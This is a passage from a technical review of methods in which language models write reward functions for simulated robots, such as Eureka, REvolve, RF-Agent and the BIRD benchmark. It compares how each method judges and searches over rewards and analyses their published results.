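The judge agreed with people on 74% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 79%. The team also used the system for behaviour that has no standard measure, such as racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. The people who watched thought one search was enough for each behaviour.

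They did eventually code a fitness function for sportsmanship, in the form of limits on contact and off-track time. The search never used it, so the final test is more convincing than a score from the judge that guided the search.

In later rounds, the filter also scores each new reward against the stored verdicts. It computes the average reward per step for both drivers in a pair and checks whether the preferred one gets more. A reward's score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the total. CARD's trajectory check is similar but uses known successes instead of preferences. Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 stored choices to do clearly better than guessing. A search collects only ten per round, so the filter probably helped little.

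Judging can take a lot of computing, since one round of ten comparisons involves up to 36,000 video frames, but training takes more. A full GT Sophy run takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each candidate trains for a fifth as long, so the 20 candidates in one search need about 40 processor-days.

### People choosing between videos

Hazra and colleagues relied entirely on people to judge the trained policies. Their system, REvolve, trains 16 policies in each of seven generations. In each generation, ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and choose the better one or declare a tie. They also tick boxes for what was good and what needs work, and the system turns the ticks into text for GPT-4 Turbo.

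The choices become scores through the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every policy starts at 1500. Before a comparison between policies A and B with ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

After a match, A's rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is A's expected result. When two new policies rated 1500 meet, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1516 and the loser falls to 1484. A policy rated 1600 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1400, so it gains only about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it is beaten.

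Elo's formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with $p = 10^{\sigma/400}$, but Elo updates ratings one result at a time, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once. Elo ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons, and the most recent ones count more. However, Elo makes it easy to add a new generation to an existing set of ratings, which is how REvolve uses it.

The main task was to drive a simulated car through a neighbourhood for 1,000 steps without crashing, using camera images and readings such as speed. In one generation the raters marked collision avoidance, lane keeping, steady speed and turning as good, and smooth steering as needing work, so GPT-4 changed the term for smooth steering. The old term shrank with the variation in steering, and the new one shrinks with its square. If the temperature is 1, a car at twice the tolerated variation used to keep 0.14 of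 the bonus and now keeps 0.02, while one at half the tolerated variation goes from 0.61 to 0.78. The coded fitness function ignores steering, so it would not have prompted this edit.

At the end, new raters compared the best policy from each method. The versions marked "coded" used a fitness function and statistics on the reward components instead of people.

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
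|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human judges | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, coded | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human judges | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, coded | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve also generates new rewards differently from Eureka, so the cleanest evidence about judges comes from comparing each method with its own coded version. The version with human judges won all six comparisons by 46 to 123 points, which corresponds to winning between 57% and 67% of the time. It also did better on the coded fitness functions, which the human raters never saw. This is a little surprising, because the coded version was optimized for that score. The tick-box comments may explain it, since they give GPT-4 more information than component statistics do. The experiment can't separate the effect of the comments from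 that of the ratings, and it covers only two random seeds.

The human driver's rating was 11 points above REvolve's, which predicts that raters would prefer the human 52% of the time. A single judgement between two equally rated policies moves each rating by 16 points, so the two are effectively tied. But the raters saw short clips. Hazra and colleagues also used the best rewards to train new policies in a setting with several other moving cars. The human driver lasted all 1,000 steps there, while REvolve's policy lasted 135 on average and Eureka's lasted 99. The coded fitness scores didn't reflect the size of this gap either, at 0.75 for the human and 0.68 for REvolve.

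A full search takes 1,400 human judgements, or about 27 hours of viewing if the two videos in each pair play one after the other. This is much less than the 5,600 processor-hours needed to train the driving policies. The bigger burden is that people have to be available after every generation. A search with more candidates also takes more of their time, because 16 policies form 120 possible pairs and 32 form 496.

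### People writing corrections

A person can also describe what is wrong with the policy instead of scoring it. In an example from Text2Reward, a robot opens a cabinet by pulling on the edge of the door. This completes the task but may damage the door and the robot, and the comment "use the door handles" fixes the problem. The user may not have thought of handles until they saw the robot open the door without them, so the comment adds to the task description as well as judging the policy.

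Ma and colleagues tried something similar with Eureka's humanoid, whose coded fitness function measures forward progress. They trained one policy per round and replaced the automatic report with a person's comment. The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The person asked for running, and GPT-4 added rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The next policy alternated its legs but waddled like a duck, with its torso close to the ground. The person asked for upright running, GPT-4 added terms for height, and the robot began hopping on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for uneven use of the legs.

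In that last edit GPT-4 also dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for it back. Ma and colleagues describe the comments as colloquial, so that they would need no expertise, but this one was about the code rather than the video, and it required someone to compare two versions of a reward function and notice a missing term. GPT-4 had also dropped a bonus for height, which the person didn't mention and which was never restored.

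A person who watches only the behaviour can't tell whether an edit worked for the reason given. One edit added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, and the robot went from jumping to waddling. But the penalty reads two positions in the robot's list of observations that, according to the code that builds the list, hold joint forces unrelated to the feet. The penalty also adds up its count over all the simulated copies of the robot, so every copy gets the same penalty whatever it does. The change must have come from the other new terms or from chance.

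Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with written comments and the other of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a bit slower and would have scored lower on the coded fitness function. Because all 20 students judged the same two policies, their agreement is good evidence about those two but little evidence of how often written comments would produce a better policy.

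## Searching over many reward programs

Once every policy in a round has a score, the next step is to choose which rewards to keep and how to make new ones from them. Eureka does both simply, and most later systems are designed to fix some part of its procedure.

### Eureka's loop

With the settings that Ma and colleagues used, one search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment code and writes 16 reward programs, each as a separate reply to the same prompt.
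2. Eureka trains a policy on every program that runs and measures the policy's fitness.
3. It picks the reward with the highest fitness in the round. If that reward also beats every earlier one, Eureka records it as the best so far.
4. It puts the round's winner into the prompt, along with its reward reflection.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 mutations, meaning edited versions of the winner.
6. Eureka repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has completed five rounds, then returns the best reward on record.

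A search that keeps improving a single reward can get stuck on a mediocre one, so Ma and colleagues restarted the search from scratch several times for each task.

Writing rewards in batches also protects the search from faulty code. If 70% of GPT-4's programs fail to run, the chance that all 16 independent replies fail is $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%, and on average about five still run. Eureka can therefore ignore broken programs instead of repairing them. The protection is weaker if something in the environment's code leads GPT-4 to make the same mistake nearly every time. At a 95% failure rate, a whole batch fails with probability $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. Returning the error message to the model, as Text2Reward does, would then work better than sampling more programs.

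The same arithmetic applies to quality. If one runnable reward in 20 trains a good policy, a batch of 16 contains a good one with probability 56%, and a batch of 80 with probability 98%. Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka could write all its rewards at once instead of in rounds. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32 on both of their benchmarks, so GPT-4 gained more from seeing how one reward had trained than from writing another 16 without that feedback.

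Picking the highest of many scores also favours rewards that scored well by chance. If 16 rewards were equally good and their scores differed only through chance in training, the top score would be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, assuming normally distributed noise. The next round would build on a reward that was no better than the ones Eureka discarded.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out another weakness, in step 4. The prompt contains the winner of the latest round, not the best reward so far. If every reward in round three is worse than the winner of round two, round four still builds on the winner of round three. Eureka returns the better reward at the end, but it uses the remaining training runs to improve a worse one.

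### Populations and islands

REvolve, the system that Hazra and colleagues built for driving, keeps a population of rewards rather than only the best one. It divides the population into islands, or groups that evolve separately. To make a new reward, it picks parents from one island, favouring those with high fitness, and prompts the model either to edit one parent (mutation) or to combine parts of two (crossover). The new reward joins the island only if its fitness is at least the island's average. Rewards can also migrate between islands.

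Crossover helps when a weak reward contains a good part. Suppose one reward for opening a drawer has a good term for reaching the handle but a poor one for pulling, while another has the opposite problem. Eureka would keep whichever scored higher and lose the other's good term. Crossover can combine the two good terms in one program. The islands slow the spread of an early high-scoring reward, whose descendants might otherwise fill the population before other ideas had time to develop.

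Hazra and colleagues report that using their operators takes no more computation than Eureka. When both systems used a coded fitness function, with 16 policies in each of REvolve's seven generations, human raters put REvolve's final policies 80 to 118 Elo points above Eureka's. That corresponds to winning 61% to 66% of comparisons, though the result again comes from only two random seeds.

### A tree of rewards

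Eureka and REvolve both discard rewards that score badly, but a single edit may turn a low-scoring reward into a good one. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree, where each reward is a child of the one it came from. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which lines of play to examine further.

Each step starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at every branch the child with the highest value of

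$$\mathrm{UCT} = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}} + 1)}{N}} + v\right)$$

UCT stands for upper confidence bound for trees. $Q$ is the child's value, which depends on its own fitness and that of its descendants, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. $N$ counts the visits to the child, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ those to its parent. The square root is large for a child with few visits, so the rule sometimes selects a reward that looks worse but has rarely been visited. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks during the search. The term $v$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. Gao and colleagues added it because early rewards on hard tasks all score close to zero, so $Q$ can't be used to tell them apart.

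For example, suppose a parent has ten visits and two children. The table leaves out $v$.

| Child | Rescaled value | Visits | UCT with λ = 0.5 | UCT with λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.9 | 6 | 1.35 | 1.08 |
| Reward B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.59 | 0.94 |

The rule picks the neglected reward B early in the search, when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the stronger reward A later, when $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.2.

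When the search reaches a reward without children, the language model writes new rewards from it. RF-Agent uses five kinds of prompt. Two ask for mutations, either to the reward's structure or only to its weights. A third asks for a crossover with high-scoring rewards from elsewhere in the tree. The fourth shows the model the reward's chain of ancestors and asks what made the changes work, and the last asks for a reward unlike several others in the tree. RF-Agent then trains a policy on each new reward and works back up the tree, moving each parent's $Q$ part of the way towards the value of its best child. A reward with a value of 0.2 whose child reaches 0.8 might rise to 0.5, so the search is more likely to return to that branch.

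Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka and the coded version of REvolve on seven Isaac Gym tasks, at 80 rewards per method. RF-Agent had the best average with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues then gave each method 512 rewards, all written by GPT-4o-mini, on ten harder tasks for two robot hands. Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the success rate of the expert's reward when the hands had to grasp and place an object, twist off a bottle cap or stack blocks. RF-Agent matched the expert's reward or did slightly better on those tasks.

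They also replaced the UCT rule with depth-first, breadth-first and greedy search on three tasks. Each did much worse than UCT on at least one task. With only three tasks and noisy training, this is modest evidence that UCT's balance between exploration and exploitation matters.

### Exchanging and reusing components

A reward needs the right terms, weights and temperatures. When a language model rewrites a whole program, it can change all of them, and a good term may fail because its weight or temperature is wrong. *R** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) separates the choice of terms from the choice of weights and temperatures.

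To find reward terms, the R* system keeps a population of reward functions whose components are separate modules. A language model mutates these functions, as in Eureka. A quarter of each batch comes from a simple program that copies a component from one stored function into another without calling the language model.

To set the numbers, the language model writes five critics, which are short programs that compare two segments of recorded behaviour and name the better one. R* then adjusts the reward's numbers, written here as $\theta$, so that the reward agrees with the critics as often as possible. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, with the strength of a segment set by its total reward $R_\theta$:

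$$P(\tau_1 \text{ beats } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_1)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_2)}}$$

This fitting takes little compute because it uses recorded behaviour and trains no new policy. However, its accuracy depends on the critics. *R** keeps a comparison only if at least three of the five critics agree. With two possible answers, at least three always agree, so the rule can reject a comparison only if critics may also declare a tie. The same model writes all five critics, so they may share a misreading of the task, which a vote would not reveal.

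Li and colleagues tested R* on eight manipulation tasks, using five rounds of 16 rewards, the same as one Eureka search. They report that policies trained with R*'s rewards learned faster and reached higher success rates than those trained with Eureka's.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over the components of a reward. It keeps a pool of reward modules, each with a name, a list of inputs and a description of its purpose. The pool starts with four to six modules. In each later round, the language model proposes three edited versions of the pool, in which it may add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. For each version, MLREF builds a reward as a weighted sum of up to five modules and trains a policy on it.

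MLREF then discards every version that scored well below the best result so far and merges the modules of the remaining versions. If two versions contain a module with the same name, it keeps the one from the better version. If no version passes, MLREF rolls back to the previous pool and tells the model which edits failed. This prevents a bad round from becoming the starting point for the next, which is the weakness Chang and colleagues identified in Eureka.

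MLREF sets each module's weight by averaging the weight that the language model suggests and the correlation, over the course of training, between the module's value and the policy's performance. When choosing which five modules to include, it adds a bonus for rarely used ones, similar to the square-root term in the UCT rule.

Correlation is a poor measure of what a module contributes. In a reward for walking, forward speed rises as the policy improves, whether or not the speed module caused the improvement. A module for upright posture may hardly change during training, because the robot stands upright from early on. Its correlation would be close to zero, although the robot might fall over without it.

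Liu and colleagues ran MLREF three times per task, with nine rounds of three policies each, and kept the best run. This took 81 trained policies, compared with 80 each for Eureka and RF-Agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rewards for all three methods. MLREF's average was 25.2% above RF-Agent's on seven Isaac Gym tasks and 6.6% above Eureka's on ten two-handed tasks, though it had the best score on only two of those ten.

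Removing the pool from MLREF lowered the average score on three tasks to 73% of the full system's. Most of that loss came from stacking blocks, where success fell from 0.31 to 0.09. The 0.31 has a standard deviation of 0.24, so even this difference is uncertain. Liu and colleagues noticed that the reduced versions often selected rewards that scored well during the search but worse in the final retraining. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would produce this pattern.

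### Three roles for one model

In Eureka, the 16 replies in a round differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random. Chang and colleagues instead give the model three different sets of instructions, which they call roles. Their system, R²E, keeps a pool of the five best rewards so far, and each role works from that pool:

- The Explorer sees the best reward and one other, and writes something structurally different from both.
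- The Guardian sees only the best reward and makes small changes for stability, such as rescaling a term.
- The Evolver combines the best reward with another from the pool and adds small changes.

The first round has no roles. In the second, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 rewards and the other two roles write two each. The Explorer's share then falls every round until the fifth, when it writes none and the other two write eight each.

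The Explorer's rewards had an average fitness of 4.9 on the task of turning a cube in a robot hand, against 17.7 for the Evolver's and 18.8 for the Guardian's. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands the roles. The averages don't show which role is most useful, because the Guardian begins with the best reward and would score well by barely changing it. Removing one role at a time lowered the results on the two tasks where they tried it, which is better evidence that each role helps.

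With Qwen3-Max writing the rewards and 80 rewards per method, R²E had the best average on all six Isaac Gym tasks and all eight tasks for two hands, ahead of Eureka, REvolve and RF-Agent. Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of rewards per round:

| Rounds × rewards per round | Policies trained | Ant: forward speed | Turning a cube: fitness | Pen: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
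| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.75 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.07 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 0.95 |

Larger budgets improved results throughout, but by less each time. The number of rounds seems to matter more than the number of reward programs per round. Five rounds of eight programs beat three rounds of 16 on every task, with 40 policies instead of 48. But the roles are used only after the first round, so a search with few rounds also makes less use of them.

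### One task behind the averages

RF-Agent, R²E and MLREF each report a headline average over Isaac Gym tasks on Ma and colleagues' scale, where training on the fitness function scores 0 and training on the expert's reward scores 1. One task, opening a cabinet drawer, distorts that average. In Gao and colleagues' results, the expert's reward scores 0.11 on the drawer and the fitness function scores 0.04, so the scale divides every improvement over the fitness function by 0.07. RF-Agent's score of 0.79 becomes 10.7, while its scaled scores on the other six tasks lie between 1.0 and 2.1. Ma and colleagues had capped such extreme scores, but the three later papers did not.

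The next table gives the average scores as published and without the drawer task. The scores for Gao and colleagues are from their GPT-4o results.

| Comparison | Method | All tasks | Without the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
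| | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| Liu and colleagues | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

Without the drawer task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka in its own paper shrinks from 0.68 to 0.15. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Eureka comes first when that task is excluded, and MLREF's lead over RF-Agent shrinks from 0.66 to 0.07. About nine tenths of MLREF's 25.2% gain on these tasks therefore comes from the drawer. Eureka often fails on the drawer, so doing well there is an achievement, but it is only one task.

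The rankings also change from paper to paper. On the humanoid, RF-Agent beat Eureka by 6.37 to 5.44 in Gao and colleagues' experiments but lost by 5.56 to 7.95 in Liu and colleagues'. The reversal on grasping and placing is larger. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Eureka's success rate was less than half the expert's, while RF-Agent matched or beat the expert. Liu and colleagues measured success rates of 0.71 for Eureka and 0.18 for RF-Agent. The experiments used different language models and different budgets, 512 rewards for Gao and colleagues and 80 for Liu and colleagues. Either difference could have caused the reversals, as could chance.

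Luck is hard to rule out because the error bars in all three papers come from retraining policies on the final reward with five random seeds. They measure how much the policies vary under one reward, but not how much the result would vary if the search were run again. Cardenoso and Caarls found that results vary a lot between runs of the search.

Researchers also tune their own method more than the methods they compare it with. Chang and colleagues chose a pool of five rewards for their method, R²E, after trying sizes from 3 to 16 on four tasks that are also part of the main comparison. Five was best on all four. With a pool of eight, R²E would have scored 6.78 on the ant task, only slightly ahead of the 6.59 and 6.72 they report for Eureka and RF-Agent.

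### Equal budgets for six methods

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compares the methods on equal terms. Its benchmark software, BIRD, implements each method as settings of a single program, so methods that share a step, such as keeping the highest-scoring reward, run the same code for it.

The researchers compared Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA on 21 simulated tasks. Ten use a robot arm, five are standard control exercises, four involve a robot helping a patient, and two have a humanoid walk or crawl. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards, except for CARD, which writes one reward at a time and trained only four policies per search. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learning algorithm within each benchmark. The team ran ten searches per method on each robot-arm and control task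 and five on each of the others, so the error bars cover the variation between searches.

REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the uncertainty. So most of the differences reported in the original papers disappeared when the methods used the same model, learner and budget.

The methods had equal but small budgets. Ma and colleagues trained ten times as many policies per task for Eureka, counting restarts. REvolve's original search trained 112 policies and used 13 islands. The BIRD team cut the islands to three so that each would have enough members. A method that keeps a large memory might gain more from a longer search, so the result applies best to searches of about 40 training runs.

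The researchers also noticed that later rounds brought smaller gains. They suggest that most rewards are weighted sums and that later edits mostly adjust the weights. RF-Agent tries to prevent this by prompting for an unusual reward.

### Which design choices helped

To find out which parts of the methods matter, the BIRD team took 30 design choices and switched them on one at a time, or in small groups where several settings depend on each other. They did this in Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks, with five searches for each combination. They measured each effect as the change in score divided by the baseline's standard deviation on that task. Four choices clearly helped:

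- **Best checkpoint by its own reward.** The system saves the policy at up to 20 points during training and keeps the one with the highest return under the candidate reward, instead of the last one.
- **Summarised feedback.** The language model receives a summary of how training went instead of the raw record.
- **Task success as fitness.** The search ranks rewards by whether the policy completes the task.
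- **A history of four turns.** The prompt includes several earlier exchanges, where Eureka's contains only the latest.

The checkpoint rule takes little compute and needs no success measure. It also fits the drawer experiments with RHYVE, in which most policies had lost their skill by the end of training.

With 30 intervals at the 95% level, one or two would exclude zero by chance if no choice had any effect, and about half of those would look like improvements. Four is more than we would expect by chance, but one of them could still be a false positive.

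The other 26 choices showed no clear benefit. They include the distinctive ideas of several systems, such as writing a design thought before the code and splitting the population into two islands. The result for islands is puzzling because REvolve, which uses them, led the main comparison. In BIRD, REvolve also differs from Eureka by showing the model a short outline of the environment instead of the full source code, and by drawing on an archive of earlier rewards in the prompt. The archive may be the more important difference, because a longer history was one of the four choices that helped, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

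The effect of adding or removing a part can also depend on the rest of the system. Gao and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues each removed parts from their own finished systems and saw results drop. This shows that those systems rely on the parts, perhaps because their designers tuned the other parts around them, but it doesn't show that the same parts would improve Eureka. The BIRD team added each part to simpler systems, which comes closer to testing what someone building a new system needs to know.

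### Width against depth

The BIRD team also tested how to divide a fixed number of rewards into rounds. They ran Eureka on the ten robot-arm tasks with 80 rewards in total and between one and 80 per round, then compared the arrangements after the first 16 rewards. At one extreme the model writes 16 rewards at once without feedback, and at the other it revises a single reward 15 times.

The arrangement made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round of 16 did worst, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' comparison and with the results for R²E. The seven flat results are partly due to easy tasks, because every arrangement will look equally good if nearly any reasonable reward solves the task. The researchers also conclude that feedback helps where the task is not already solved.

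Changing the number of rewards written per round during the search also made little difference. One schedule started with 40 rewards and tapered to five, and another increased from five to 40. Their average success rates were within 0.01 of each other, and within 0.03 of searches that kept the number constant.

### A recipe of simple choices

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started with RDA, in which a vision-language model judges the policy, and tested 24 configurations on four of the harder robot-arm tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five design choices to RDA. The model writes a design thought before the code, and the system keeps the best checkpoint by its own reward. The judge scores on a continuous scale and receives the simulator state as well as images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher. A second version,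 ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards by the benchmark's reference reward instead of the judge's score.

ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second over all 21 tasks. The ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to how often a search by one method beat a search by another on each task. The paper's text says that ERA-U beat every supervised method except REvolve, which contradicts ERA-U's second place. REvolve and ERA-U are probably too close to separate, but ERA-S has a clearer lead over REvolve. Results on individual tasks were more mixed, and an older method had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

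The search for ERA-U was noisy. Most of the 24 configurations trained 24 to 30 policies per search, usually with early stopping, while the final one trained 40 without it. The final configuration beat RDA's success rate by 0.21. A configuration two steps earlier, without the checkpoint rule, beat RDA by only 0.01, but it also used about a third as many simulation steps, so the checkpoint rule may explain only part of the improvement. The two recipes still ranked first and second on the 14 tasks that were not used to develop ERA-U, which is better evidence. The researchers present the recipes as a demonstration that a small search over simple choices can beat the published methods, and they expect further search to do better.

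Their results cover only robot control in simulation, and Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. The choice of model could matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o in MLREF, the average score on three tasks fell to 41% of its original value, a bigger drop than removing any part of the system caused. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, excluding the drawer task, RF-Agent's lead over Eureka was 0.42 with GPT-4o-mini but only 0.15 with the stronger GPT-4o. A clever search may be needed only to make up for a weak model's poor first attempts, which would help explain why the methods were so hard to tell apart in BIRD. The evidence is thin, because R²E led Eureka by 0.23 on the same measure with Qwen3-Max, a newer model than GPT-4o.

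## Results on simulated hands, arms and walking robots

The claim that generated rewards outperform those written by experts rests mainly on the evaluation that Ma and colleagues published with Eureka in 2023.

### The 2023 evaluation

The evaluation covered 29 tasks and ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, including balancing a pole on a cart, hovering a quadcopter, opening a cabinet, turning a cube in a robot hand and making a humanoid run. The other 20 used two Shadow Hands, which are five-fingered robot hands, for tasks such as opening scissors, stacking blocks or tossing an object from palm to palm. GPT-4 wrote the rewards. Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward and averaged the scores of the policies' best checkpoints. They did the same for the human-written reward shipped with each task, for the fitness function used directly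 as a reward (the "sparse" baseline), and for Language to Rewards, an earlier system in which the model only sets parameters for ready-made reward terms.

Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks. In their results section, they report that it matched or beat the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract counts ties as wins.

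Language to Rewards performed comparably on simple tasks such as balancing the pole but much worse on robots with many joints, even though Ma and colleagues had built its terms from parts of the human rewards. For the humanoid, its reward targeted a torso height of 1.1, a speed of 3.6 and a heading straight at the target. The speed term fell at any speed above or below 3.6, although the task was to run as fast as possible. The policy did no better than one trained on the fitness function alone.

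### The human-normalised score

The tasks have different units, so Ma and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Method} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|}$$

Each name stands for the fitness of policies trained on that reward. Suppose the sparse reward gives a success rate of 0.2, the human reward 0.6 and a generated reward 0.8. The generated reward's gain over the sparse reward is 0.6 and the human reward's is 0.4, so the generated reward scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ma and colleagues would call this a 50% improvement, although the success rate rose by only a third. Their reported mean gain of 52% is also a percentage of the gap between the sparse and human results.

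Eureka limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, with 1 as human level. A single task can therefore add at most 2 to the total gain over human level. A mean gain of 0.52 over 29 tasks is a total of about 15, so eight tasks at the limit could produce all of it even if the generated rewards only matched human level on the rest. The average could reflect a broad improvement or a large one on about a quarter of the tasks.

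The absolute value in the denominator matters only when the human reward does worse than the sparse one. In that case, a score of 1 no longer means "as good as the human". For example, if the sparse reward reaches 0.6, the human reward 0.4 and the generated reward 0.8, the generated reward scores 1 and the human reward scores −1.

The scale also depends on the results of the sparse-reward runs. For the quadcopter, whose fitness is minus its distance from the target, Gao and colleagues measured −1.35 with the sparse reward, while Chang and colleagues measured −0.34. The human reward did about equally well in both papers. A generated reward that reaches a fitness of −0.04 scores about 1.2 against Chang and colleagues' baselines and 1.03 against Gao and colleagues'.

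### Spinning a pen

Eureka's best-known result is on pen spinning, a task in neither benchmark. Ma and colleagues replaced the cube that a Shadow Hand turns in an existing environment with a pen, without changing the physics. A spinning pattern is a fixed sequence of target poses. When the pen reaches one pose, the environment switches to the next, and reaching all of them completes one cycle.

Training had two stages. Eureka first searched for a reward for turning the pen to random poses, and the policy trained with the best reward it found. The same policy then continued training under that reward, with the fixed sequence of poses as its targets. After this fine-tuning, it spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Policies trained only on the first stage, or on the sequence from scratch, could not complete a single cycle.

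All three policies used the same reward, so the difference came from the order of training, which the researchers chose. A plausible reason is that an untrained hand following the sequence faces the same first pose until it happens to reach it, while random targets are sometimes close to where the pen already is. Ma and colleagues did not train with the human-written cube reward in the same two stages, so their comparison doesn't test their claim that manual reward engineering could not solve pen spinning. The result is good evidence that a generated reward can support a very difficult skill, but much weaker evidence that a human-written one could not.

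### What "human-level" means

Ma and colleagues describe Eureka as "human-level reward design", comparing its rewards with those the task designers shipped with the benchmark. Those designers were active researchers in the field, but they needed rewards that made the tasks learnable and may not have tried to maximize the score on the benchmark's fitness function. Eureka selects its rewards by that score. In the tossing task described earlier, the human-written reward also included a term for correct rotation, which the fitness function ignores, and Eureka probably scored higher by weakening that term.

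The number of attempts also differs. One Eureka search trains up to 80 policies, and the published scores are for the best of five searches, so each generated reward was chosen from as many as 400 candidates. Each human reward is a single candidate, developed through an unknown amount of trial and error. A fair comparison would give an expert the same simulator, fitness score and 400 training runs, but Ma and colleagues did not run one.

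The main counterargument is that the generated rewards had to succeed under training settings tuned for the human-written ones. Ma and colleagues noticed that training was less smooth under Eureka's rewards than under the human-written ones and suspected that the settings were the cause. This did put the generated rewards at a disadvantage, but its size is hard to estimate because the search also discarded any reward that did badly under those settings. Retuning the settings for both kinds of reward would show how much it mattered.

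As mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues also started some Eureka searches from a human reward. They did this on several two-handed tasks, some where Eureka had done well against the human reward and some where it had not. They removed unnecessary variables from the human reward, used it in place of GPT-4's first batch, and continued the search as usual. Each result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka.

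The win over the human reward is unsurprising, because Eureka keeps the best reward it has tried and the human reward was already among them. The win over ordinary Eureka is more informative, because it means the model gains from seeing even a poor human reward. It therefore makes sense for someone who already has a working reward to give it to the model, since improving that reward is easier than inventing one.

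### The same tasks with newer models

Three papers from 2026 report reruns of Eureka on the Isaac Gym tasks with other language models. Each rerun used 80 rewards per task, the budget of a single search. The table gives the fitness for each task. Higher is better, including for the negative numbers, which are errors with a minus sign.

| Task | Human reward, Gao and colleagues | Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka, GPT-4o | Human reward, Chang and colleagues | Eureka, Qwen3-Max | Eureka, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
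|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant running | 6.75 | 4.87 | 5.77 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 12.35 |
| Humanoid running | 5.89 | 3.29 | 5.44 | – | – | 7.95 |
| Quadruped following commands | −0.03 | −0.67 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Quadcopter hovering | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Allegro hand turning a cube | 11.41 | 13.87 | 22.55 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 25.48 |
| Shadow Hand turning a cube | 8.56 | 10.81 | 12.27 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 17.11 |
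| Arm opening a cabinet | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In the original evaluation, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on every Isaac Gym task. Here it lost on four of seven tasks with GPT-4o-mini, on two of seven with GPT-4o and clearly on one of six with Qwen3-Max. Part of the difference comes from the language model, and part probably comes from the number of searches, since Ma and colleagues reported the best of five. When Cardenoso and Caarls reran Eureka, they also found that the best search did better than the average one. Eureka can therefore beat the human reward when given several attempts, but a single attempt is less dependable.

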